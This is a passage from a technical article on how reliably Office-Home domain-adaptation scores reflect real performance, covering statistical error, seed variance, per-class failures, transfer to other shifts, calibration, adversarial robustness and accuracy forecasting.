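At 80% accuracy, the standard error of the twelve-pair average is 0.19 points if the three tasks that share a target domain err independently ($\rho = 0$) and 0.33 if they always err on the same images ($\rho = 1$). The actual $\rho$ lies between these values and is probably not near 0, since an 18-by-18-pixel drawing is hard to recognize whichever source domain the model was trained on. Art contributes 38% of the sampling variance because it is the smallest domain.

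Treating the three tasks as independent would therefore make the average look more certain than it is. Language-model evaluations have the same problem when several questions refer to one passage. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing such evaluations, handles it by resampling whole groups of related items. For Office-Home, that would mean resampling target images and keeping each image's three results together.

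The re-run tested on only a fifth of the images, so at 65% accuracy the standard error of a method's mean is between 0.5 and 0.9 points.

### Comparing two models on the same images

A comparison between two models is more precise than these figures suggest, provided both models label the same images. Some pictures are hard for every network. If a test set happens to contain many of them, both scores drop and the difference between the scores hardly changes. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) expresses this with the usual formula for the variance of a difference,

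$$\mathrm{Var}(A - B) = \mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A, B),$$

where the covariance is positive if the models tend to fail on the same items. With right-or-wrong answers, only the images on which exactly one model is right affect the comparison. If model A alone is right on a share $b$ of $n$ images, and model B alone on a share $c$, the lead is $b - c$ and its standard error is

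$$\sqrt{\frac{b + c - (b - c)^2}{n}}.$$

Pairing helps more when the two models make similar mistakes. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) cites measurements on ImageNet in which two models were both right or both wrong about 25 percentage points more often than independent mistakes would produce. If the same held on Clipart for two models with accuracies of 70% and 71%, exactly one of them would be right on 16.6% of the 4,365 images. The standard error of the one-point lead would then be 0.6 points with pairing and 1.0 without it, too large in either case to settle which model is better.

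In the re-run, DANN's losses of 0.2 and 1.0 points could easily be due to chance on fewer than 900 test images. AFN's loss of 3.4 points on Clipart to Product is about 1.5 standard errors without pairing and 2.3 with it. That loss is probably real, although the worst of twelve results is more likely to look large by chance.

One calculation can take account of both the pairing and the shared images. For each target image $i$, let $d_i$ be the number of its three tasks in which model A is right, minus the number in which model B is right, divided by three. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is then

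$$\frac{1}{4}\sqrt{\sum_t \frac{\mathrm{Var}_t(d_i)}{n_t}}.$$

A paired comparison of two models needs each model's answer for every image, which a table of accuracies doesn't contain. For this reason, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends that authors publish paired differences and their standard errors.

Comparing methods on the same test images also makes rankings on older benchmarks somewhat more trustworthy. *Cold Case* (2019), a study of the MNIST handwritten digits, argues that a reused test set stays valid for choosing between classifiers much longer than for estimating their error rates. That supports using Office-Home to rank methods, as long as the leads are large enough and researchers tuned the methods with equal effort.

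### Variation between training runs

Pairing doesn't remove the variation from training. Two runs of the same method start from different random weights in the classifier head and process the images in different orders, so they end with different accuracies.

*INSURE* (2023), a domain generalization method, used one fixed random seed for its main results and then repeated the training with five seeds. Its average over the four domains of the PACS dataset ranged from 88.7% to 89.6%. On the cartoon domain alone, the range was wider, from 84.2% to 86.4%. Averaging hides much of this variation because a seed that raises the score on one domain often lowers it on another.

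Results can vary between random initializations by nearly as much as a method improves them. In *Addressing Parameter Choice Issues in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Aggregation* (2023), a source-only model averaged 50.9% on five tasks from a reduced version of DomainNet, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points over three initializations. The paper's method, which combines models trained with different settings, averaged 53.1% with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. The 2.2-point gain is about twice its standard error.

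If a method's accuracy on each Office-Home pair varies independently by one point between runs, its twelve-pair average varies by $1/\sqrt{12} \approx 0.3$ points. Sampling error at 80% accuracy is about the same size, and the two combined come to roughly 0.4 points. A lead of a few tenths of a point from single runs is therefore weak evidence that one method is better. Averaging doesn't reduce variation that affects all pairs together, such as the effect of a badly chosen learning rate.

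Three runs, the usual number, give only a rough idea of the spread in accuracy. If accuracies are normally distributed, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the measured one. *Attention Drift Regularization with Adaptive Initialization for Domain-Robust Visual Recognition* (2026) reports that adding its regularizer to one training method cut the standard deviation over three seeds from 1.79 points to 0.15. The spread probably shrank, but three runs are too few to establish that it shrank twelvefold.

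Some authors check their gains this way. *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) repeated a comparison of CDAN with an improved version on several DomainNet pairs, using three seeds, and found average gains close to those first reported. It also reports the median accuracy over the last five epochs, which guards against picking one lucky checkpoint. Qi and colleagues report standard deviations over three runs in an appendix.

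### Equal weights for unequal domains

Weighting the four target domains equally makes little difference on Office-Home, because three of them are almost the same size. Weighting them by number of images instead would change DANN's gain in the re-run from 3.1 to 3.3 points.

The choice of weighting matters more on Office-31. Amazon has 69% of the images but is the target in only two of the six pairs, and DANN helps much less there than on the two small camera domains. Weighting the pairs equally gives DANN an average gain of 5.4 points, while weighting them by image count gives 3.5. Neither weighting is wrong, since a user usually has one target and the size of a research dataset has no bearing on how common that kind of image is in the user's work.

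The mean also gives a target's three sources equal weight, although a user with several labeled collections would pick the best one. A source-only ResNet-50 reaches 69.5% on Art when trained on Real-World photographs and 57.1% when trained on clip art. If only the best source for each target were counted, the source-only average would rise from 62.6% to 67.4%, and MCC's gain would shrink from 7.2 points to 5.9.

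*PAS* proposes a score for choosing the best source without target labels. The method averages the features of each source class to get a center, then measures the distance from each target image to its nearest center, $d_1$, and to its second nearest, $d_2$. The score is the mean of $(d_2 - d_1)/d_2$ over the target images. It is high when most target images lie clearly closer to one source class than to any other. In the paper's tests, the score correlated strongly with accuracy after adaptation, though a target image can lie clearly closest to the wrong class.

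### Weak classes

A model can fail completely on one class with little effect on the average. Office-Home has 65 classes, so misclassifying every image of one class in every domain would lower the average by about 1.5 points. Misclassifying all 15 images of Art's smallest class in the three tasks with Art as the target would lower it by 0.15 points.

Office-Home papers rarely report accuracy by class, but VisDA-2017 papers usually do, because that dataset has only 12 classes. In the results that Yu and colleagues list, DANN raises mean accuracy from 52.4% to 57.4% but lowers accuracy on five of the twelve classes, including plants, where it falls from 81.0% to 51.9%.

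The ranking can also change when methods are compared on their worst class. SSRT has a slightly higher mean than CDTrans, 88.8% against 88.4%, but it recognizes only 43.1% of trucks, while CDTrans recognizes 62.8%. Even SHOT, an older CNN method with a mean of 82.9%, gets at least 57% on every class. VisDA's mislabeled trucks may account for part of the low truck accuracy.

Adaptation can make a weak class weaker. *Hard Class Rectification for Domain Adaptation* (2020) measured per-class precision and recall for a pseudo-labeling method adapting from Webcam to Amazon in Office-31. For some classes, most of the model's confident predictions were wrong, or it made few correct ones. Such a class gets few useful pseudo-labels, so further training does little to improve it. The paper argues that many applications depend more on the worst class than on the average. Its example is anomaly detection,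 where a system should catch every type of anomaly.

Office-Home's fairly even class sizes hide a related weakness. *Implicit Class-Conditioned Domain Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) tested methods on a version of the dataset in which classes common in the source are rare in the target. Many did no better than source-only training in per-class accuracy. Part of the problem was easy to fix, since sampling every source class with equal frequency raised one method from 55.4% to 58.5%.

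### Other summaries of the same results

The table summarizes the twelve accuracies from the ResNet-50 re-run in three ways other than the mean. MinEnt is a simple baseline that only makes the predictions on target images more confident.

| Method | Mean | Worst pair | Pairs below source-only | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 62.6 | 41.7 | – | – |
| AFN | 63.7 | 42.5 | 3 | 3.4 |
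| DANN | 65.7 | 48.3 | 2 | 1.0 |
| CDAN | 66.0 | 49.9 | 3 | 1.0 |
| MinEnt | 66.7 | 47.9 | 0 | – |
| MCC | 69.8 | 53.6 | 0 | – |

MCC is best by every measure. The choice between CDAN and MinEnt depends on the user's priorities, because CDAN does better on the worst pair and MinEnt never does worse than the source-only model. The worst pair is Product to Clipart in all six rows, so on this benchmark the worst-pair column mostly measures performance on clip art. The number of pairs below source-only adds more information, but it counts a loss of 0.2 points the same as a loss of 3.4, so it should be read alongside the last column.

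A few papers already report accuracy on the worst pair. *A Source-Free Approach for Domain Adaptation via Multiview Image Transformation* (Sutradhar, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) includes the minimum and maximum in its Office-Home table. Its method has a higher mean than the CLIP-guided method DIFO (84.0% against 83.1%) but a lower minimum (67.7% against 70.1%). Its range is also wider than DIFO's, although the paper describes its performance as reliable and consistent across all tasks. The minimum column also needs checking, because it lists 59.3% for the method TPDS, while the same row gives 56.8% for Product to Clipart.

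## Does a high Office-Home score predict reliability elsewhere?

A high Office-Home score only partly predicts reliability elsewhere. A pretrained network that does well on Office-Home without adaptation usually does well on other kinds of image too, but the gain from an adaptation method carries over much less reliably. Methods that raise accuracy on clip art often lower it on photographs from another continent or on recent satellite images. Office-Home accuracy also doesn't measure whether a model's confidence is justified or how easily someone can fool it.

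### Place, time, sensor and population

Office-Home's four domains differ mainly in style. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh et al., 2021) notes that most tests of adaptation for image classification also use shifts in style, from photographs to sketches, cartoons, product pictures or renderings.

In many applications the images remain photographs and something else changes. A wildlife camera is moved to a new forest, where the vegetation behind the animals is different. Land use in satellite images changes over the years. Hospitals stain tissue differently and treat different patients. Several such changes can happen at once. *SatoyamaCT* (2026) presents a dataset of night-time infrared pictures of crop-damaging animals in Japan that varies region, camera placement, type of image and illumination, and states that no earlier framework varied all four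 within one dataset.

In the scene-recognition task in *UDA-Bench*, where adaptation lowered accuracy with every kind of pretraining, a ResNet-50 learns to recognize 205 kinds of scene from photographs taken in the USA and is tested on photographs taken in Asia. The table gives accuracy on the photographs from Asia. ToAlign is an alignment method from 2021.

| Pretraining | Source-only | MemSAC | MDD | ToAlign | DALN |
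|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 34.55 | 32.98 | 30.84 | 30.42 | 26.85 |
| Places-205 | 41.95 | 40.16 | 37.90 | 34.90 | 36.23 |

With the same ImageNet pretraining, all four methods raised accuracy on DomainNet's photograph-to-clip-art transfer by 0.9 to 9.3 points. A newer backbone is more accurate on images from Asia, but only because it recognizes scenes better in general. *UDA-Bench* measured accuracies of 42.5% for Swin and 36.1% for ResNet-50 on those images, but all five backbones lost 20 to 21.3 points when going from images of the USA to images of Asia.

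The scene photographs come from *GeoNet*, by Kalluri, Xu and Chandraker (2023), who also built a corresponding test with 600 kinds of object. They ran eight adaptation methods on both tests, in both directions. All 32 results were below the source-only model's, although on objects the best method was only 0.1 points lower in one direction and 0.3 in the other.

To explain the losses, they split each image into a background $b$ and an object $f$, and assumed that the two are independent once the class is known:

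$$P(x, y) = P(b \mid y)\,P(f \mid y)\,P(y).$$

Each factor can differ between continents. A kitchen may have different walls and floors, a mailbox may have a different design, and baseball stadiums are more common in the USA. Giving all classes similar numbers of images shrank the drop from the USA to Asia from 20.1 to 12.9 points on scenes and from 19.4 to 15.4 on objects. Class proportions therefore seem to account for about a third of the first drop and a fifth of the second. These estimates are rough because balancing also removed about a quarter of the classes.

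The scene test puts adaptation methods at a disadvantage when they adapt from American to Asian images. The unlabeled Asian images came from a Flickr tag search, while the Asian test images came from an older, hand-labeled dataset, so the methods adapted to a somewhat different collection from the one they were tested on. This can't explain the losses when adapting from Asian to American images, because the American training and test images have the same origin. Default settings may explain some of those losses.

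### Which results carry over

Kim and colleagues tested the same networks on Office-Home and on images from camera traps, which photograph passing animals automatically. All five of their adaptation methods raised both large backbones' average scores on Office-Home. But on images from cameras in new places, seven of the ten combinations of method and backbone scored below the source-only model. The largest loss was 15 points, for DANN with ConvNeXt-XL.

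The backbones themselves transferred much better. Kim and colleagues list source-only results on both datasets for seven smaller networks. The correlation between the Office-Home average and camera-trap accuracy is about 0.90, and Swin-S is the best on both. Seven networks is a small sample, but the result fits the general pattern that better pretrained features help on most kinds of photograph.

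Sagawa and colleagues tested adaptation on a wider range of shifts. Their benchmark adds unlabeled data to WILDS, a collection of datasets with shifts that occur in practice. The table gives results on new domains for the four tasks where they tried most methods. FixMatch and Noisy Student train on pseudo-labels for distorted images, and SwAV pretrains on the unlabeled images with self-supervision.

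| Method | Camera traps, macro F1 | Satellite land use, worst region | Tumor slides, new hospital | Poverty maps, correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 32.2 | 34.8 | 82.0 | 0.49 |
| CORAL | 27.9 | 34.1 | 77.9 | 0.36 |
| DANN | 31.9 | 34.6 | 68.4 | 0.33 |
| Pseudo-labels | 30.3 | 33.7 | 67.7 | – |
| FixMatch | 31.0 | 32.1 | 71.0 | 0.30 |
| Noisy Student | 32.1 | 37.8 | 86.7 | 0.42 |
| SwAV | 29.0 | 36.3 | 91.4 | 0.45 |

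(Macro F1 combines precision and recall for each species and then averages over species.)

Only Noisy Student and SwAV beat the source-only model, and only on satellite land use and tumor slides. Faulty code is unlikely to explain these poor results, because every method except CORAL beat the source-only model when Sagawa and colleagues adapted from photographs to sketches in DomainNet. The camera-trap test was also harder than ordinary adaptation, since its unlabeled images came from cameras other than the test cameras. The methods could in principle have made better use of the unlabeled images, because the network reached 44.0 on camera traps and 58.7% on satellite images when given their true labels.

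*RLSbench* (Garg, Erickson and colleagues, 2023), a later benchmark, includes both Office-Home and two of these tasks. It compares nine adaptation methods, trained with the same choices, on eleven image datasets. The table gives average accuracy for five of the methods. SENTRY trains on target images for which the model's predictions stay consistent under distortion.

| Method | Office-Home | Satellite land use | Tumor slides |
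|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 59.5 | 69.0 | 77.0 |
| DANN | 66.1 | 60.1 | 86.7 |
| CDAN | 66.2 | 60.8 | 85.5 |
| FixMatch | 65.5 | 68.4 | 86.3 |
| SENTRY | 65.4 | 51.1 | 86.8 |
| Noisy Student | 60.5 | 68.9 | 79.3 |

All nine methods did better than the source-only model on Office-Home and the tumor slides but worse on satellite images. Across the methods, the gain on Office-Home correlates at about 0.7 with the gain on tumor slides and at about −0.6 with the gain on satellite images. These correlations are rough because several of the methods are variants of one another. But their sign depends on the second dataset, which leaves little basis for predicting a method's effect on a third.

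Studies can find opposite effects even on the same dataset. On the tumor slides, DANN lost 13.6 points in Sagawa and colleagues' test and gained 9.7 in this one. Sagawa and colleagues chose settings using a labeled validation hospital and reported results for one new hospital, while the later study used source images to choose settings and averaged results over new and familiar hospitals. Results also vary widely by chance. In the earlier study, DANN's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.2 points between training runs.

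### Different class proportions

Office-Home's classes are fairly similar in size in every domain, so it hardly tests what happens when class proportions change. In the earlier example, where mugs make up half of the source and 90% of the target, perfect alignment made errors unavoidable. With pseudo-labels, a model trained on equal numbers of mugs and buckets labels about half of the ambiguous target pictures as buckets and then trains on those labels, even though nearly all of those pictures show mugs.

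Garg and colleagues measured the effect of changing class proportions by resampling the target data of 14 datasets, including text and tables. The proportions ranged from unchanged to severely shifted, which gave 560 source-target pairs. On images, the popular methods usually helped when the proportions changed little. Under the most severe change, all of them except Noisy Student did worse than the source-only model.

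Two corrections work with almost any method. The first, re-sampling, balances the training data, using true labels for the source and pseudo-labels for the target. The second, re-weighting, changes the finished classifier. If $f_j$ is its probability for class $j$ and $\hat{p}_t(j)$ is the estimated share of that class in the target, the new probability is

$$f'_j = \frac{\hat{p}_t(j)\,f_j}{\sum_k \hat{p}_t(k)\,f_k}.$$

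An image with a 0.4 probability of being a mug and 0.6 of being a bucket would get the label "bucket". If mugs make up 90% of the target, adjusting for this raises the probability of "mug" to $0.36/(0.36 + 0.06) \approx 0.86$.

The class shares have to be estimated from unlabeled images. Suppose the classifier labels 90% of mugs and 20% of buckets as "mug" on held-out source images, and labels 83% of the target images as "mug". If $q$ is the share of mugs in the target, then $0.9q + 0.2(1 - q) = 0.83$, so $q = 0.9$.

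This assumes that the classifier makes the same kinds of mistake in both domains, which is not true when the style changes. If it recognized only 60% of clip art mugs, it would label 56% of the target images as "mug", and the equation would give $q \approx 0.51$. The correction would then do almost nothing, even though the target contains nine mugs for every bucket.

Garg and colleagues report that the two corrections together often add 2 to 10 points when class proportions change a lot. Averaged over all degrees of change, the benefit is smaller and uneven. Adding both corrections to CDAN raised its score from 85.5% to 88.5% on tumor slides but lowered it from 60.8% to 55.2% on satellite images and from 66.2% to 65.1% on Office-Home. Its average over the eleven image datasets rose by 0.9 points.

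Class proportions also change over time at a single site. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (Jeon, Tian and colleagues, 2026) covers 546 camera traps, each followed for at least six months. At an average camera, two species accounted for about 71% of the images, and the mix could change sharply from one month to the next.

BioCLIP 2, a model similar to CLIP, can classify more than 800,000 species by name. Fine-tuning it on each camera's past images with their true labels made it less accurate on later images at every one of 20 cameras chosen to cover a wide range of difficulty. Average per-class accuracy was 53.2% after fine-tuning, compared with 75.8% for the zero-shot model. Fine-tuning with true labels should be easier than unsupervised adaptation.

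Change over time was only part of the cause. When the researchers trained on labeled images from the whole period, ordinary fine-tuning still did worse than the zero-shot model at 214 of the 546 cameras. Rare species had too few images, and common ones dominated the training. A different training method raised the average on the 20 cameras to 82.2%. It trains a small number of added weights instead of the whole network, and its loss accounts for the number of images per species, so the network doesn't learn to favor a species just because it is common.

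### Classes missing from the source

In the standard version of Office-Home, every target image shows one of the 65 known classes. A wildlife camera can photograph a species missing from the training set, and *WildIng* (2026) studies transfer between regions that may share no species. A classifier with a fixed list of classes mislabels every image of something outside that list. If it labels 85% of familiar objects correctly and a fifth of the images show something unfamiliar, its overall accuracy is 68%. Plain alignment makes unfamiliar objects harder to detect because it pulls their features toward those of known classes.

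*GeoNet* includes a test in which the two continents share 62 classes and each has 138 more that the other lacks. The model has to name the shared classes and reject the rest as unknown. DANCE, the best of three methods designed for this setting, correctly named 38.5% of images from the shared classes, compared with 70.7% for a model trained with target labels. DANCE rejected 78.7% of the unknown images. *GeoNet* combines shared-class accuracy and the rejection rate in a harmonic mean, which is 51.8% for DANCE. The harmonic mean is low if either rate is low, so a method can't score well by rejecting everything.

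### Confidence

Someone who uses a classifier often needs to know which answers to check. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 0.8 confidence are right. The usual measure of miscalibration sorts predictions into bins by confidence and compares confidence with accuracy in each. With $n_b$ of the $n$ images in bin $b$, the expected calibration error is

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\bigr|.$$

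Suppose a model labels 60 images with 0.95 confidence and gets 48 of them right (80%). It labels 40 more with 0.60 confidence and gets 24 right (60%). The second group is perfectly calibrated, but the first is off by 0.15. The first group makes up 60% of the images, so the calibration error is $0.6 \times 0.15 = 0.09$.

Office-Home accuracy doesn't depend on how well a model is calibrated. For example, two versions of CLIP that differ only in temperature have identical Office-Home scores but can have very different calibration.

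Some adaptation losses directly reward confidence. In the earlier example of information maximization, the model gave three target images probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 for "mug", and training moved these toward 1, 1 and 0. If the second image shows a bucket and the other two predictions are correct, the model gets two of three right both before and after training. Its average confidence rises from 0.8 toward 1, so with all three images in one bin, the calibration error grows from 0.13 toward 0.33.

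Ximei Wang and colleagues found this trade-off in 2020 in experiments that included Office-Home. The adapted models became more accurate but less well calibrated. The usual remedy is to choose a temperature that makes confidence match accuracy on held-out labeled images. In unsupervised adaptation, those images come from the source domain, where the model makes fewer mistakes, so the chosen temperature tends to leave it overconfident on the target domain.

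Recent work on calibration has moved to other datasets. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) uses the camera-trap photos, satellite images and tumor slides from WILDS. *SatoyamaCT* reports calibration error, how well a model detects unseen species, and how its error rate falls when it may decline to answer. Researchers could add such measures to Office-Home using only the models' probabilities, without collecting new images.

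### Deliberate attack

An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered slightly in order to make a classifier fail. The standard attack, projected gradient descent, assumes that the attacker has the model's weights. Starting from an image $x$ with label $y$, it repeats the step

$$x^{k+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_\epsilon\Bigl(x^k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(h(x^k), y)\bigr)\Bigr),$$

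where $\mathcal{L}$ is the classification loss of the model $h$. Each step moves every color value a little in the direction that raises the loss. The clipping keeps every value within $\epsilon$ of the original. With $\epsilon = 2/255$, no color value changes by more than two of its 255 levels, which is hard to see.

Desale, Mishra and Sinha (2026), in *A Step Towards Robust Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning*, applied 20 steps of this attack to models adapted on all twelve Office-Home pairs. These are some of the average accuracies:

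| Method | Clean images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| DANN | 57.8 | 1.4 |
| DANN's pseudo-labels with adversarial training | 52.9 | 40.3 |
| DART | 56.5 | 40.7 |
| SFT+RL, with CLIP | 69.4 | 54.5 |

Ordinary adaptation gives almost no protection against adversarial attacks. DANN has the highest accuracy on clean images, and by far the lowest under attack, of the seven methods the researchers compared with their own. Adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked images with the correct labels or pseudo-labels, restores most of the lost accuracy but lowers accuracy on clean images by about five points. DART, a 2024 method that combines alignment with adversarial training, lowers it by less.

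SFT+RL, the researchers' own method, starts from CLIP with a ViT-B/32 encoder. It first trains a new classifier and CLIP's last projection layer on clean and attacked source images. Then it adds target images with confident pseudo-labels, starting with a threshold of 0.85 and lowering it to 0.7. (Despite the name, this second stage is pseudo-labeling and uses no conventional reinforcement learning.)

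Its lead over DART under attack averages 13.8 points, but ranges from 4 points on Clipart to 20 on Art. It is unclear how much of that lead comes from the method, because Desale and colleagues don't say which backbone the other methods used. The clean score of 69.4% is below the 71.8% that CLIP reaches with a ResNet-50 and no further training, so the added robustness probably lowers clean accuracy. A user whose images come from a trusted camera may not want that tradeoff.

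### Forecasting accuracy on a new domain

If a model's score on one benchmark doesn't reliably predict its accuracy elsewhere, a user could try to estimate that accuracy from unlabeled images of the new domain. Unlike a validator, which only has to rank models, this estimate has to be close to the model's true accuracy.

The simplest forecast uses a pattern that John Miller and colleagues described in 2021 as accuracy-on-the-line. Across many models, accuracy on familiar images and accuracy on shifted images often lie close to a straight line after a change of scale:

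$$\Phi^{-1}(a_T) \approx m\,\Phi^{-1}(a_S) + c.$$

Here $a_S$ and $a_T$ are source and target accuracy, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. With $m = 1$ and $c = -1$, a model with 84% source accuracy would get 50% on the target, and one with 98% would get about 85%.

The five backbones in *UDA-Bench* follow such a line more closely under some shifts than others. The correlation between plain source and target accuracy is 0.98 for the shift from American to Asian scenes, but only 0.75 for the shift from bird photographs to bird drawings. ConvNeXt-T is almost five points more accurate than ResNet-50 on the photographs, but the two are level on the drawings.

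Tumor slides are a well-known case where accuracy on familiar data fails to predict accuracy on new data, and Sagawa and colleagues' results show that this affects adaptation methods too. Source-only training, CORAL, pseudo-labels and FixMatch all score between 90.4% and 91.3% on familiar hospitals, but between 67.7% and 82.0% on a new one. The two methods with the highest accuracy on familiar hospitals do worst on the new one. Garg and colleagues found a smaller effect across their image datasets, where stopping training at the best source accuracy instead of the best target accuracy lowered target accuracy by about two points.

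Even when a line exists, finding its slope and height takes target labels. Agreement-on-the-line, which Christina Baek and colleagues introduced in 2022, avoids this by using pairs of models:

1. Train several models on the source.
2. For each pair, measure how often the two give the same answer on held-out source images and on unlabeled target images.
3. Fit a line to these agreement rates.
4. Use the same line to convert each model's source accuracy into a forecast of its target accuracy.

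The method relies on the observation that when accuracies follow a line, the agreement rates of neural networks tend to follow nearly the same one. When accuracies don't follow a line, agreement rates usually don't either, which gives some warning that the method may fail. Baek and colleagues found in 2024 that fine-tuned copies of one foundation model reliably showed this pattern only if each copy had started with a different random classifier head. Adaptation could also break the pattern, since models trained on similar pseudo-labels may give the same wrong answers.

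Forecasting accuracy with a confidence threshold requires only one model. Suppose the model classifies 80% of held-out source images correctly. Average thresholded confidence, a method from 2022, finds the confidence that 20% of those images fall below, say 0.65. If 45% of the target images fall below 0.65, the method forecasts 55% accuracy on the target. This works if the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones equally well in both domains. A model trained by information maximization may be almost certain about every target image, and the forecast would then be close to 100% whatever its real accuracy.

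In the 2026 camera-trap study, Jeon and colleagues tested whether a foundation model's confidence predicts its accuracy. BioCLIP 2's zero-shot accuracy was above 90% at 161 of the 546 cameras and between 50% and 80% at 162, so a user would benefit from knowing in advance which kind of site they had. The model's average confidence at each camera correlated moderately with its accuracy there, but many cameras were far from the trend. Simple rules that used confidence or image features to decide whether to update a model at a given time did about as well as random guessing.

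No forecast of accuracy from unlabeled images can be reliable in general because, as with validators, a model that swaps two classes can look the same as one that gets both right. Labeling a few target images makes it possible to tell them apart. With 100 images drawn at random, the standard error of the measured accuracy is at most five percentage points, small enough to distinguish a camera on whose images the model is 90% accurate from one where it is 60% accurate.
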